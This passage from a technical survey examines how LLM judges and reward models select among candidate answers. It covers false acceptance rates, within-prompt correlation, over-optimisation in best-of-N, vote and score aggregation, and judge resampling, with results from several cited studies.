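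The policy's strength mainly affected the false acceptance rate. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to contradict themselves or make visible slips, while strong models more often make one early error and reason consistently from it, which is harder for a judge to notice.

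Checking can improve the weaker policy's accuracy much more than the stronger one's. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct solutions from both policies, and that the weaker policy is right 50% of the time and the stronger one 80%. With the false acceptance rates implied by those figures, 32% and 83%, the formula gives a ceiling of 75% for the weaker policy, a gain of 25 points, and 82% for the stronger one, a gain of two points.

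Zhou and colleagues saw the same narrowing in practice. On moderately easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B led Gemma2-9B by 10.3 points before filtering and by 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. When the problems were very easy or very hard, or the model generating the answers was strong, GPT-4o helped little more than a 7-billion-parameter judge, mostly because neither helped much.

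These judges gave verdicts rather than scores, so the experiment can't show whether a separate threshold for each policy would have removed the effect, as it did for Iyengar's reward models. The judges also accepted a slightly larger share of correct answers from stronger policies, which would fit a general shift towards leniency.

In legal reasoning, verifiers also help less when the policy is stronger. *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (Romano, Schwarz and Giofrè, 2025) compared reward-model selection with majority voting on five sets of multiple-choice questions. With 16 samples, a large reward model trained on legal data beat majority voting by a relative 4.5% when the policy had 3 billion parameters, but by only 1.2% when it had 70 billion. But on one exam with 32 options per question, the same reward model beat majority voting by about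 10% even with the largest policy. Majority voting is hard to beat when there are few possible answers, and it is the baseline for verifiers wherever answers can be counted.

### Measures that hide poor selection

Developers often validate a judge by pooling its scores over many tasks and correlating them with reference scores. The correlation can be high even if the judge is useless for selecting candidates. For example, if every candidate is good on an easy task and poor on a hard one, a judge that gives every candidate 90 on the easy task and 20 on the hard one will correlate strongly with the reference scores. But best-of-N only compares candidates for the same task, and this judge gives all of those the same score.

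*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tests GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four candidate responses with reference scores, and GPT-5 rated each response from 0 to 100. The correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 across all responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, so the overall correlation mostly reflected agreement about which prompts had higher-scoring responses.

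To measure the quality of the decisions, Landesberg used recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random pick that the judge achieves. GPT-5 recovered 21%. It chose the best of the four responses 32% of the time, against 25% for a random pick. Five other judges, tested on 500 prompts, show how closely recovery follows the correlation within prompts:

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
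|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 becomes useful when the correlation within prompts reaches about 0.4, though this threshold comes from this dataset and could differ elsewhere. Iyengar found a smaller version of the same gap in programming agents. A correct candidate outscored a wrong one 79% of the time when the two could come from different tasks, and 75% of the time when both came from the same task.

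Ties caused much of GPT-5's trouble. Although the scale ran to 100, the judge used only about 20 different values, and two responses to the same prompt received the same score 67% of the time, leaving the system to pick at random. When Landesberg asked the judge to compare two responses directly, ties fell from 60% to 4% of pairs and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. But with four candidates and a strict limit on tokens, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response separately, both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a pilot with GPT-5. Finer scores can also reduce ties, as the section on combining judgments discusses.

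Rescaling the scores does little to help the verifier pick the right candidate, because it preserves their order, and the order decides which candidate wins. When Landesberg rescaled the scores to match the reference values, the pooled correlation improved by about 23% on average, but recovery hardly changed.

Including easy comparisons in a test set can also make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful responses to the pools, the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21% to 67%, though the judge hadn't changed. Test candidates should therefore be as similar to each other as those the finished system will produce, which usually means drawing several samples from one policy. In a small trial of this kind, with 24 prompts, the pooled correlation was 0.70 but recovery was only 2%.

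### How judges did as selectors

JETTS (Judge Evaluation for Test-Time Scaling) is a benchmark that measures what judges contribute to the final answer. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters chose among ten responses to each prompt. One response was greedy, meaning that the policy always took the most probable next word, and the other nine were random samples. A judge's helpfulness score is 0 if its choices are no better than always submitting the greedy response, and 1 if it always finds the best response available.

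| Selector | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 |
| Best reward model | 0.113 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.095 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 |
| Random choice | −0.193 |

Even the best judges captured less than a fifth of the possible gain. Random choice scores below zero because greedy responses are better than the average sample, so a judge can beat random choice and still do worse than the greedy response. Judges helped most with following instructions and somewhat with mathematics, but most of them made programming results worse. In mathematics, none reliably beat a majority vote, and judges much smaller than the policy tended to lower its accuracy.

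Comparing responses in pairs usually worked better than rating each one separately, but ten responses required 45 comparisons. When judges rated responses separately from 1 to 5, they gave so many high scores that several responses often tied for first place. Results could then range from very poor to nearly perfect, depending on how the ties were broken.

JETTS also showed that a conventional benchmark can understate the difference between judges. On RewardBench, which asks judges to pick the better of two responses, the 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Critic was only about four points less accurate than the 70-billion-parameter version. On JETTS, the smaller version gave less than a quarter of the larger one's benefit. This is probably because the two responses in a RewardBench pair come from different models, so differences in style can give away the better one. Responses from a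 single policy offer fewer such clues.

All ten judges are now old, and GPT-5.2's recovery in Landesberg's test suggests that newer judges select much better. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because Landesberg measured improvement over a random pick, while JETTS measured it over the greedy response.

### When more candidates make results worse

A candidate can score high because it is good or because the verifier overrated it. As the number of candidates grows, the winning score becomes more extreme, and verifier error is more likely to have contributed to it. Over-optimisation is the point at which raising the score further lowers true quality.

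Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a substitute for human judgment. A reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the truth, or "gold" standard, and its preferences trained smaller reward models. They then ran best-of-N with the smaller models' scores and tracked the gold score of each winner. It rose at first and later fell, following

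R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The quantity d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far selection has moved the submitted outputs away from the policy's ordinary ones. For best-of-N this divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so multiplying N by ten adds only about 2.3. They chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted an experiment with N up to 60,000.

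The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is five times β, the peak comes at about 1,400 candidates. Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Random error alone would not make the gold score fall. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then a fixed fraction of any rise in the score is real (half, if the variances are equal). The winner's true quality is lower than its score, but it still improves as N grows. Because the gold score does fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must behave differently at the extremes. In the example of the judge that gives 10s, the decline occurred because candidates at the very top of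 the scale were less reliable than those just below.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of training data to the picture. They show that the achievable gain grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons that trained the reward model and K is the divergence. For best-of-N, K is close to log N, so N should grow roughly in step with M. Drawing candidates beyond that point brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation.

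Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the theoretical limit by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction over this range, with up to 8,192 candidates per prompt and a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. Growth proportional to the square root of log M fitted the results well, while growth proportional to M or to the square root of M fitted badly. For the smallest reward models, log M fitted about as well as its square root.

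*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2025) works out when the best number of samples is finite. In its model, the policy's answers are numbers scattered around an average, and the judge rewards answers close to its own target. More samples keep reducing the error if that target is close enough to the truth, but if it is far enough off, the error falls at first and then rises.

Suppose the policy's answers centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the truth is 1 and the judge's target is 3. One sample has an average squared error of 2. Picking the sample closest to the judge's target lowers the error to 0.9 with two samples and about 0.5 with five, because the target is on the same side of 0 as the truth. With ten samples, the chosen answer starts to overshoot the truth and the error rises to 0.6. With unlimited samples, the chosen answer matches the judge's target, so its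 error is the same as the judge's, which is 4.

In a 2026 conference talk, Halder and Pehlevan gave a condition that applies to any policy and judge. Selection helps if higher scores go with smaller errors, at least when the selection is gentle. Pushing it hard can backfire if large errors are most common where scores are unusually far from their average.

In a test with language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered school mathematics problems and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, judged the answers. The results improved up to a certain number of samples and then got worse. With a strong reward model that checked each step, the error kept falling, but slowly. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, doubling the number of samples removed about 12% of the remaining error. The paper describes the agreement with its theory as qualitative, so the formula shouldn't be used to calculate the best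 number of samples for a real judge.

A system can reduce the damage from scoring errors by choosing a candidate at random, with higher-scored candidates more likely to be picked. Halder and Pehlevan found that with an imperfect judge, a moderate preference for high scores beat both choosing uniformly at random and always taking the top score. They also found that the best preference was stronger for better judges.

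### What to measure before relying on a verifier

A pilot with n scored samples per task can show where best-of-N stops improving. Sort a task's samples by score, highest first. If there are no ties, the sample in position i wins a random draw of N with probability

C(n − i, N − 1) / C(n, N)

The expected success of best-of-N on that task is the sum of these probabilities over the correct samples, with tied samples sharing their probabilities equally. Plotting the average over tasks against N, next to coverage, shows how often the verifier picks a correct sample when there is one, for N up to n.

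The following measurements help to explain a disappointing curve:

1. Measure ranking accuracy within tasks, as the share of pairs from the same task in which the correct candidate outscores the wrong one. Leave out candidates that are much worse than the system would produce.
2. Measure the true and false acceptance rates separately for easy, medium and hard tasks, and put them into the formula together with the policy's accuracy on those tasks.
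3. Count how often two candidates for the same task receive the same score, and how often several tie for first place.
4. Check what share of the top-scored candidates are correct, and read the wrong ones to see what they have in common. If precision at the very top is lower than just below it, use fewer candidates or a softer form of selection.
5. Compare the result with a random pick, the greedy response and, where answers can be counted, a majority vote.
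6. Repeat all of this whenever the policy changes, since a stronger policy can raise the false acceptance rate of a verifier that has not changed at all.

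## Getting varied and better-reasoned judgments from one judge

When a judge is the weak part of a system, a developer can use more computation on its judgments before looking for a replacement. The judge can assess the same candidate several times or reason for longer before giving a verdict. Repeated assessment only helps if the result can vary between samples.

### Which judges can gain from resampling

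A scalar reward model gains nothing from resampling, because it gives the same response the same score every time. The same is true of reward models that score each step of a solution, so *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* left them out of its voting tests. A generative judge, by contrast, can give a different score on each call.

Some models, such as CLoud, write a critique as a generative judge does, but then use a separate output layer to turn the text into a number, as a scalar judge does. Liu and colleagues built a version of CLoud on Gemma-2-27B, which is also the base of DeepSeek-GRM. Averaging its scores over eight samples raised its accuracy at picking the best response, averaged over four benchmarks, from 68.5% to 68.8%. The critiques differed a lot between samples, but the scores barely changed. Checking a judge for variety therefore involves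 looking at its scores as well as its text.

On questions with checkable answers, a scalar reward model built on the same base model as DeepSeek-GRM picked the right response 66.7% of the time, compared with 59.8% for DeepSeek-GRM. DeepSeek-GRM did better on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, scoring 69.0% to the scalar model's 57.9%. If a scalar model is already the more accurate verifier for a task, it may not matter that it can't be resampled.

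### How DeepSeek-GRM meets both conditions

DeepSeek-GRM writes its own principles for each question before it criticises and scores the responses. Liu and colleagues first tested whether the choice of principles matters. They had GPT-4o write principles for each item and kept only those that had led it to correct scores. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, an untrained Gemma-2-27B picked the better response 59.1% of the time without principles, 64.0% with its own and 68.0% with the filtered ones. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own principles (76.1% to 75.9%) but reached 77.8% with the filtered ones. The filtering relied on correct answers that a real system wouldn't have, but the test showed that better principles would help.

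Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate sampled judgments that ranked the best response highest, leaving out items that were too easy because every sampled judgment was right. The second stage is reinforcement learning. A judgment gets a reward of +1 if it scores the best response higher than all the others, and −1 otherwise, including for ties. The principles and critiques are not rewarded directly, so they improve only because better ones lead to correct rankings more often.

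When the judge is in use, the software shuffles the responses before each sample so that any bias toward the first position doesn't favour the same response every time. It then adds up each response's scores. Eight scores from 1 to 10 give a total between 8 and 80, which makes ties less likely than with a single score.

The "meta" reward model mentioned earlier filters the judgments. It takes the question, the responses and one judgment, then predicts whether the judgment ranked the best response first. Its training data included correct and incorrect judgments from DeepSeek-GRM itself. The system keeps the highest-rated half of the judgments and adds up their scores.

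The paper gives an example with two JavaScript programs that generate a number sequence, one of which adds a stray term. In the first judgment, the judge found a mistake in both programs and gave each an 8. In the next two, it identified the faulty program and gave it 5 and 7, while the correct one got 9 and 10. The correct program won 27 to 20 in total. The filter rated the first judgment −15.8 and the others 1.3 and 1.7, so dropping the lowest-rated judgment would have made the totals 19 to 12.

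The table shows average accuracy on the four benchmarks, with the gain over one sample in brackets.

| Judge | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM, all scores added | 67.9% | 70.6% (+2.7) | 71.0% (+3.1) |
| DeepSeek-GRM with the filter | – | 72.0% (+4.1) | 72.8% (+4.9) |
| CLoud, scores averaged | 68.5% | 68.8% (+0.3) | – |

These gains are measured from a low baseline, since the single judgment in the table was sampled at a temperature of 0.5. With greedy decoding, one DeepSeek-GRM judgment scored 69.9%, so most of the 2.7-point gain from voting only made up for what random sampling had lost. Compared with one greedy judgment, voting gained 0.7 points with eight samples and 1.1 with 32. Adding the filter raised those gains to 2.1 and 2.9 points, so filtering contributed more than voting alone.

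The gains also varied between benchmarks. With eight samples, voting added 5.1 points on RMB but only 0.8 on questions with checkable answers. The filter added another 2.7 points on the checkable questions but lowered the RMB score by 0.7.

Liu and colleagues also trained a version that wrote no principles. It scored 67.5% with one greedy judgment and 68.0% with eight samples, about 2.5 points below the full model in both cases. They conclude that principles are crucial both for scaling and for single judgments. The evidence is weaker for scaling, because voting added 0.5 points without principles and 0.7 with them.

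On RewardBench, one of the four benchmarks, 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter judge matched a single judgment from a 671-billion-parameter version (88.5% versus 88.4%). The larger model had completed only the first training stage, with less data, so the comparison makes voting look better than it would against a fully trained model.

### When longer reasoning helps

*Heimdall* (Shi and Jin, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a judge to reason at length about competition mathematics, rewarding it for correct verdicts. The judge reads a problem and a solution, works through them, and ends with 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. Training left out problems that the model writing the solutions had always solved or always failed, because the judge could have got those right just by guessing how hard the problem was.

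During training, the judge's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 62.5% to 94.5% and its reasoning grew longer. Training also changed the model's weights, so the longer reasoning may not explain the gain. Accuracy rose fastest early on, when the length was still fluctuating, and levelled off later as the length grew steadily. Shi and Jin attribute the later growth in length to the hardest problems, which needed more reasoning.

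They then sampled up to 64 judgments of each solution without changing the judge's weights. Majority voting raised accuracy to about 97.5%, removing more than half of the remaining errors. On AIME 2025, which they hadn't used to choose the final version of the judge, accuracy levelled off at about 96.0% as they added more samples.

In its reasoning, the judge worked forward through the solution to see whether each step was valid, and backward by testing whether a result satisfied the conditions of the problem. The judge transferred fairly well to proofs, which it had not seen in training. In a test of ten olympiad proofs, it accepted both correct ones and rejected seven of the eight flawed ones. Shi and Jin report that it can miss a proof's unstated assumptions.

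*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute* tests reasoning models not specially trained as judges. They had to find the first mistake, if any, in each of 3,400 mathematics solutions. A judge could review the whole solution in one pass, or check each step in a separate call that also included the earlier steps. The scores below are F1, which combines how often a judge finds the first mistake in a flawed solution with how often it recognizes that a correct solution has no mistakes.

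| Judge | One pass | Vote of eight passes | Separate check of each step | Separate checks, eight votes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

Solutions averaged between seven and eight steps, so the methods in the two middle columns need about the same number of calls. Of the two, checking each step worked better. The method in the last column needs about 60 calls per solution, and it raised both 32-billion-parameter judges above the 78.3 reached by a specially trained 72-billion-parameter step scorer.

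The paper concludes that accuracy rises steadily with the number of reasoning tokens. But the extra tokens came from separate checks and repeated votes, so the result doesn't show that lengthening a single line of reasoning helps. The easiest problems were also an exception for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, whose score fell from 83.9 in one pass to 80.3 with separate checks. More checks create more chances for a false alarm. If each check wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, a correct eight-step solution has a 15% chance of being marked wrong. Voting on each step can remove random false alarms, and the score rose to 86.6 with voting.

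Training a judge to make use of more tokens can help further. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write long reasoning when checking steps. With the same number of tokens, it beat a prompted judge by 7.2% on part of the same benchmark.

### When longer reasoning doesn't help

Liu and colleagues found much less benefit when they used DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, as a general judge. They tested it on 300 items from RewardBench, and it scored slightly below their own 27-billion-parameter judge while writing far more. The results by category differ sharply:

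| Category | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-GRM-27B, one greedy judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 97.1% | 94.1% |
| Difficult chat | 73.7% | 78.3% |
| Safety | 73.3% | 88.0% |
| Reasoning | 95.6% | 83.8% |
| Average | 84.9% | 86.0% |

With 300 items, the difference of about one point in the average could easily be chance. The gaps on safety and reasoning are probably too large to be chance. The reasoning category is mostly mathematics and code, the kinds of task on which longer reasoning helped in the other two papers. On safety, a judge has to know what counts as an acceptable response, and it may not learn that by reasoning for longer. Unlike DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-GRM was trained to judge, so the comparison can't separate the effect of long reasoning from that of the training.

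DeepSeek-GRM learned to write longer judgments where the extra length helped. After reinforcement learning, its judgments grew most on reasoning items and became slightly shorter on safety items.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found a similar pattern in individual cases. Reasoning helped when a judge had to check intermediate steps, as in mathematics and code. It made little difference when the better answer was obvious, and it hurt when it introduced irrelevant considerations.

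Small judges can also be misled by the solution they are checking. In *SLMJury* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter judge's accuracy in checking answers to one set of school mathematics problems fell from 96.0% to 85.5% when its token limit rose from 10 to 8,192. The errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer, where the judge followed the plausible steps to the wrong conclusion. But on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, longer reasoning raised a 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6%.

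*Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham, V and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar failure in fact-checking called "reasoning drift", in which a model abandons a correct line of thought after misreading part of the evidence. The researchers found it in about 34% of the claims in a set about numbers. In one case, a model had evidence that payments sent to Kenya from abroad exceeded 400 billion shillings, but it called the evidence conflicting because it failed to see that a second source gave an equivalent amount in dollars. The researchers sampled several lines of reasoning and trained a small model to choose among them, which worked better than a majority vote.

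However, longer reasoning can help judges on tasks without checkable answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), small judges learned from examples written by a stronger judge at low, medium or high reasoning effort. Those trained on higher-effort examples agreed more closely with the stronger judge, which can itself be wrong.

Newer models also benefit from more reasoning, with some exceptions. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tests judges on the work of agents that operate a computer. More reasoning effort improved most measures, and a smaller model with high effort often beat a larger one with low effort at a lower cost. But some judges did better with no reasoning than with a little, and higher effort generally made the judges worse at recognising impossible tasks.

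A developer should therefore try two or three levels of effort on labelled items and compare the results by task type. An average over all types could hide a gain on mathematics and a loss on safety, as it did for DeepSeek-R1.

### The repeat-judgment test

A developer can measure how much repeated judgments would help before using them in a finished system. The developer takes a set of items with known answers, asks the judge about each one perhaps 32 times with the settings the system will use, and records how often the verdict is right.

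As with votes over candidates, voting can only help where the verdict varies and the right verdict is the most common one. An invented set of 100 items shows the effect:

| How often the judge is right on the item | Items | Expected correct with one judgment | Expected correct with a majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 75% of the time | 20 | 15 | 19 |
| 30% of the time | 10 | 3 | 1 |
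| Never | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 80 |

More votes can't raise this judge's accuracy above 80%. A filter that always recognised a soundly reasoned judgment might raise it to 90%, because it could select the occasional sound judgment on items the judge usually gets wrong. The last ten items need a different judge, better instructions or new evidence.

The same 32 judgments are enough to plot accuracy against the number of votes. For example, we can estimate the accuracy of nine votes by drawing nine of the 32 at random, taking the majority, and repeating this many times. Shi and Jin did this with 64 judgments of each solution and 2,048 random draws for each number of votes.

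Correct and wrong candidates need separate curves, because voting can affect them differently. If a judge accepts a particular wrong candidate 80% of the time, that candidate will win a majority of nine votes about 98% of the time. Voting can therefore raise a lenient judge's false acceptance rate.

As with coverage, too few repeats can make a rare correct verdict look impossible. This matters for a filter, which needs at least one good judgment to select, but not for a majority vote, which would fail on such an item anyway.

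*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) shows that one judge's repeated verdicts can vary much more on some tasks than on others. Two small OpenAI models each compared the same pairs of responses 50 times, for 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority, but the median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. About a third of the tasks got the same verdict every time, while on eight tasks per judge, more than 20% of verdicts went against the majority. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, so verdicts on ordinary pairs may vary less.

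It took eleven judgments, on average, to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability. Yagubyan had no correct answers to compare with, so this number measures only stability, and a stable judge can still be wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that agreed with themselves more than 95% of the time but strongly favoured one position. Qwen 3 8B chose its favoured position about 69% of the time, even though each pair appeared in both orders.

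The items that the judge always gets wrong are worth reading because they often share a cause. In *Heimdall*, the judge missed the only correct solution to each of three problems, all of which involved spatial reasoning. Some apparent errors are mistakes in the labels. When Liu and colleagues reviewed a sample of DeepSeek-GRM's failures, they disagreed with a few of the benchmark's answers. One item they counted as a failure has a debatable label, which ranks a response that lists "updated real-time prices" for cryptocurrencies above one that admits it has no live data.

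### Four ways to vary the judgments

If the test shows too little variation, or the same mistake every time, a developer can change how the judge samples or what input it gets.

| Source of variety | What changes | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | The random choice of words | Occasional slips in reasoning |
| Order shuffling | The position of each response | A preference for one position |
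| Varied criteria | What the judge looks for | A flaw that the usual criteria miss |
| Varied prompts | The wording of the instructions | Dependence on a particular wording |

Raising the temperature is the easiest way to vary a judge's answers, but its effect on accuracy depends on the model. Random sampling lowered DeepSeek-GRM's single-judgment accuracy by two points. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), single-judgment accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% at every temperature. In the paper's main test, using eight judgments raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5% for GPT-5.4 and from 72.3% to 82.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at about five times the cost. These gains are much larger than DeepSeek-GRM's, so older results may understate how much voting helps current judges.

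Some variation remains even at a temperature of 0, because of small differences in how servers carry out the calculations. Using eight judgments at temperature 0 still gained 4.6 points in the same paper. In Yagubyan's tests, setting the temperature to 0 cut the share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that frontier judges changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts when asked again at temperature 0 or with a random string added to the prompt.

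Raising the temperature does little to correct a judge's preference for one position, because the preference affects every sample. Shuffling the order of the responses makes that preference favour each one equally often. Suppose a judge would score two responses 7 and 6.5 on quality but adds a point to whichever comes first. In one order the scores are 8 and 6.5, and in the other 7 and 7.5. The verdicts split evenly, but the totals of 15 and 14 favour the better response. Shuffling therefore works better when scores are added than when wins are counted. It requires no extra judgments if a system already draws several. It is still useful with recent models, since Norman and colleagues found a noticeable position bias in GPT-5.4, though almost none in Claude Opus 4.6.

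Varied criteria can direct the judge to different parts of a response, but only good criteria help. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the principles written by DeepSeek-GRM, its accuracy on difficult chat comparisons rose from 76.1% to 78.1%. Principles that GPT-4o wrote itself had made no difference. In the tests of GPT-5.4, adding criteria to the prompt gained 3.0 points with one judgment and 2.1 points with a vote of eight, so the criteria corrected some errors that repetition alone did not.

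Rewording a prompt can change a judge's verdict, but the new verdict may be no better. Yagubyan wrote two prompts with the same meaning, and the judge's majority verdict differed between them in 5 of 20 cases. *JudgeMoE* (2026) reports a test that began with two judges and added versions of the same models with different prompts. The judges' errors became more alike on average, and performance fell slightly. A model can repeat its mistakes when its prompt is reworded, while different models might make more independent errors.

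A fair comparison of these methods gives each one the same number of judgments. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) does this to study the order in which a prompt lists the possible scores. It draws ten judgments per item with one fixed order, ten with random orders and ten with a balanced set of orders that rotates the scores through the positions. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) combines two response orders with three sets of criteria, one of which treats any material error as grounds for rejection. A developer can run a similar comparison on labelled items and count how many of the judge's consistent mistakes each change corrects and how many correct verdicts it makes wrong.

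## Turning many judgments into one score

The rule for combining a judge's several judgments can change which candidate wins. Some rules use only the existing judgments, while others need more calls to the judge. The table lists the main options, roughly from least to most compute.

| Method | Added cost | Error it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Repeated judgments | Occasional wrong verdicts |
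| Mean score | None beyond the same judgments | Loss of the margin between candidates |
| Expected score | None, but needs token probabilities | Rounding and ties |
| Separate criteria | One call per criterion | Attention to only one aspect of the work |
| Pairwise tournament | Several comparisons per candidate | Scores that mean different things in different calls |
| Second judge | One or more calls per objection | Invented flaws |

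### Votes and means

Suppose a judge scores two programs from 1 to 10 in each of five judgments:

| Judgment | Program A | Program B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | A |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | A |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | A |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | A |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | B |
| Result | Mean 7.0 | Mean 7.4 | A wins the vote 4 to 1 |

Program A wins the vote, but program B has the higher mean. Perhaps in the fifth judgment the judge traced A on an empty input and concluded that it crashes. The mean picks the better program if the crash is real, and the vote does if the judge was wrong. Neither rule takes the reason for the low score into account. Running A on an empty input would show whether it crashes, and a later section covers tools of that kind.

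Adding votes soon stops helping. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* tested this with six judges, which decided whether a research report or a coding agent's work met a single criterion. Most of the gain came within three to five votes. On coding work, DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 3.3 points with three votes, 4.3 with five and 4.0 with nine. On research reports, no judge gained more than 1.2 points at any number of votes.

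On coding work, one judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 0.6 points higher with three votes than with a single judgment, but 3.6 points lower with nine. On about a fifth of the criteria, most of its nine judgments were wrong. A single judgment was right on 10.5% of these criteria, a vote of five on 4.4% and a vote of nine on none. The zero follows from how the group was defined, but the drop from 10.5% to 4.4% shows that voting reinforces the judge's usual mistakes. The size of the overall drop is uncertain because the test covered only about 170 coding criteria. The agents had failed to meet roughly 30 of these, and the scoring gives those 30 as much weight as all the others combined, so one changed verdict can move the result by one or two points.

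### A narrow split and a consensus

A vote also discards how close the result was. Nine judgments produce the same winner whether they split 5 to 4 or all agree, though a 5 to 4 split is barely better than a coin toss. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues use the whole pattern of votes, including ties, in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025; ICML 2026).

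Forcing a judge to pick a winner can bring out its bias toward one position. On 336 pairs of translations that people had rated as equal, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the first position more often than the second by 14.5 percentage points, and this gap shrank to 3.1 points when the prompt allowed ties. But the number of ties depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Across three slightly different prompts, the same model's tie rate ranged from 12.4% to 37.6%, so its raw tie count can't be taken at face value.

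Their method starts from the number of votes for A (a), for B (b) and for a tie (c), out of n in total, and computes

s = ½ log((a + 1)/(b + 1))

t = log((c + 1)/(n + 1))

Here s measures how far A is ahead, and t rises as ties become more common. A win for A has weight e^(βs), a win for B has weight e^(−βs), and a tie has weight e^(η + γt). Dividing each weight by the sum of all three gives the probability of that outcome. The developer fits β, η and γ once, on a small set of labelled pairs, so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

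The final step picks the verdict with the lowest expected error, where choosing the wrong winner counts as an error of 2 and confusing a win with a tie counts as 1. Under this rule, a response wins only if its probability of being better is above one half. With invented values of β = 1, γ = 1 and η = 1.6, a 5–4 split in favor of A gives probabilities of 44% for A, 36% for B and 20% for a tie, so the verdict is a tie. A 9–0 split gives A 80%, so A wins.

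The fit also corrects for a judge that calls ties too often. With four votes for A, none for B and five ties, the same values give a tie. If the labelled pairs had shown that many of this judge's ties were really wins, the fitted η would be lower. At η = 0, A's probability is 68% and A wins.

Dadkhahi and colleagues report that the method beat majority voting and several other rules on translation quality and on a reward-model benchmark. On translation, it matched or exceeded individual human raters in agreement with the raters' consensus. The method helps less with best-of-N, where the system has to submit an answer. As long as β is positive, A's probability exceeds B's exactly when A has more votes, so a forced choice between two candidates gives the same result as a vote that ignores ties. The method is useful where a tie is an acceptable verdict, or where a later step needs to know how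 confident the judge is.

### Expected scores from token probabilities

Scores can also tie. Kwok and colleagues studied this on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. Each candidate is a record of everything the agent did. When Gemini 2.5 Flash gave each record a whole-number score, 26.7% of the comparisons between two records were ties.

A judge model computes a probability for each possible score, as it does for every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, but an ordinary judge keeps only the score it picks. LLM-as-a-Verifier, a method from Kwok and colleagues, averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, to get an expected score. If a judge gives program A an 8 with probability 60% and a 7 with probability 40%, the expected score is 7.6. If it gives program B an 8 with probability 90% and a 9 with probability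 10%, the expected score is 8.1. The most likely score is 8 for both programs, so keeping only that score would leave them tied.

The full formula also averages over criteria and repetitions:

R(x, y) = (1/CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, y) φ(v_g)

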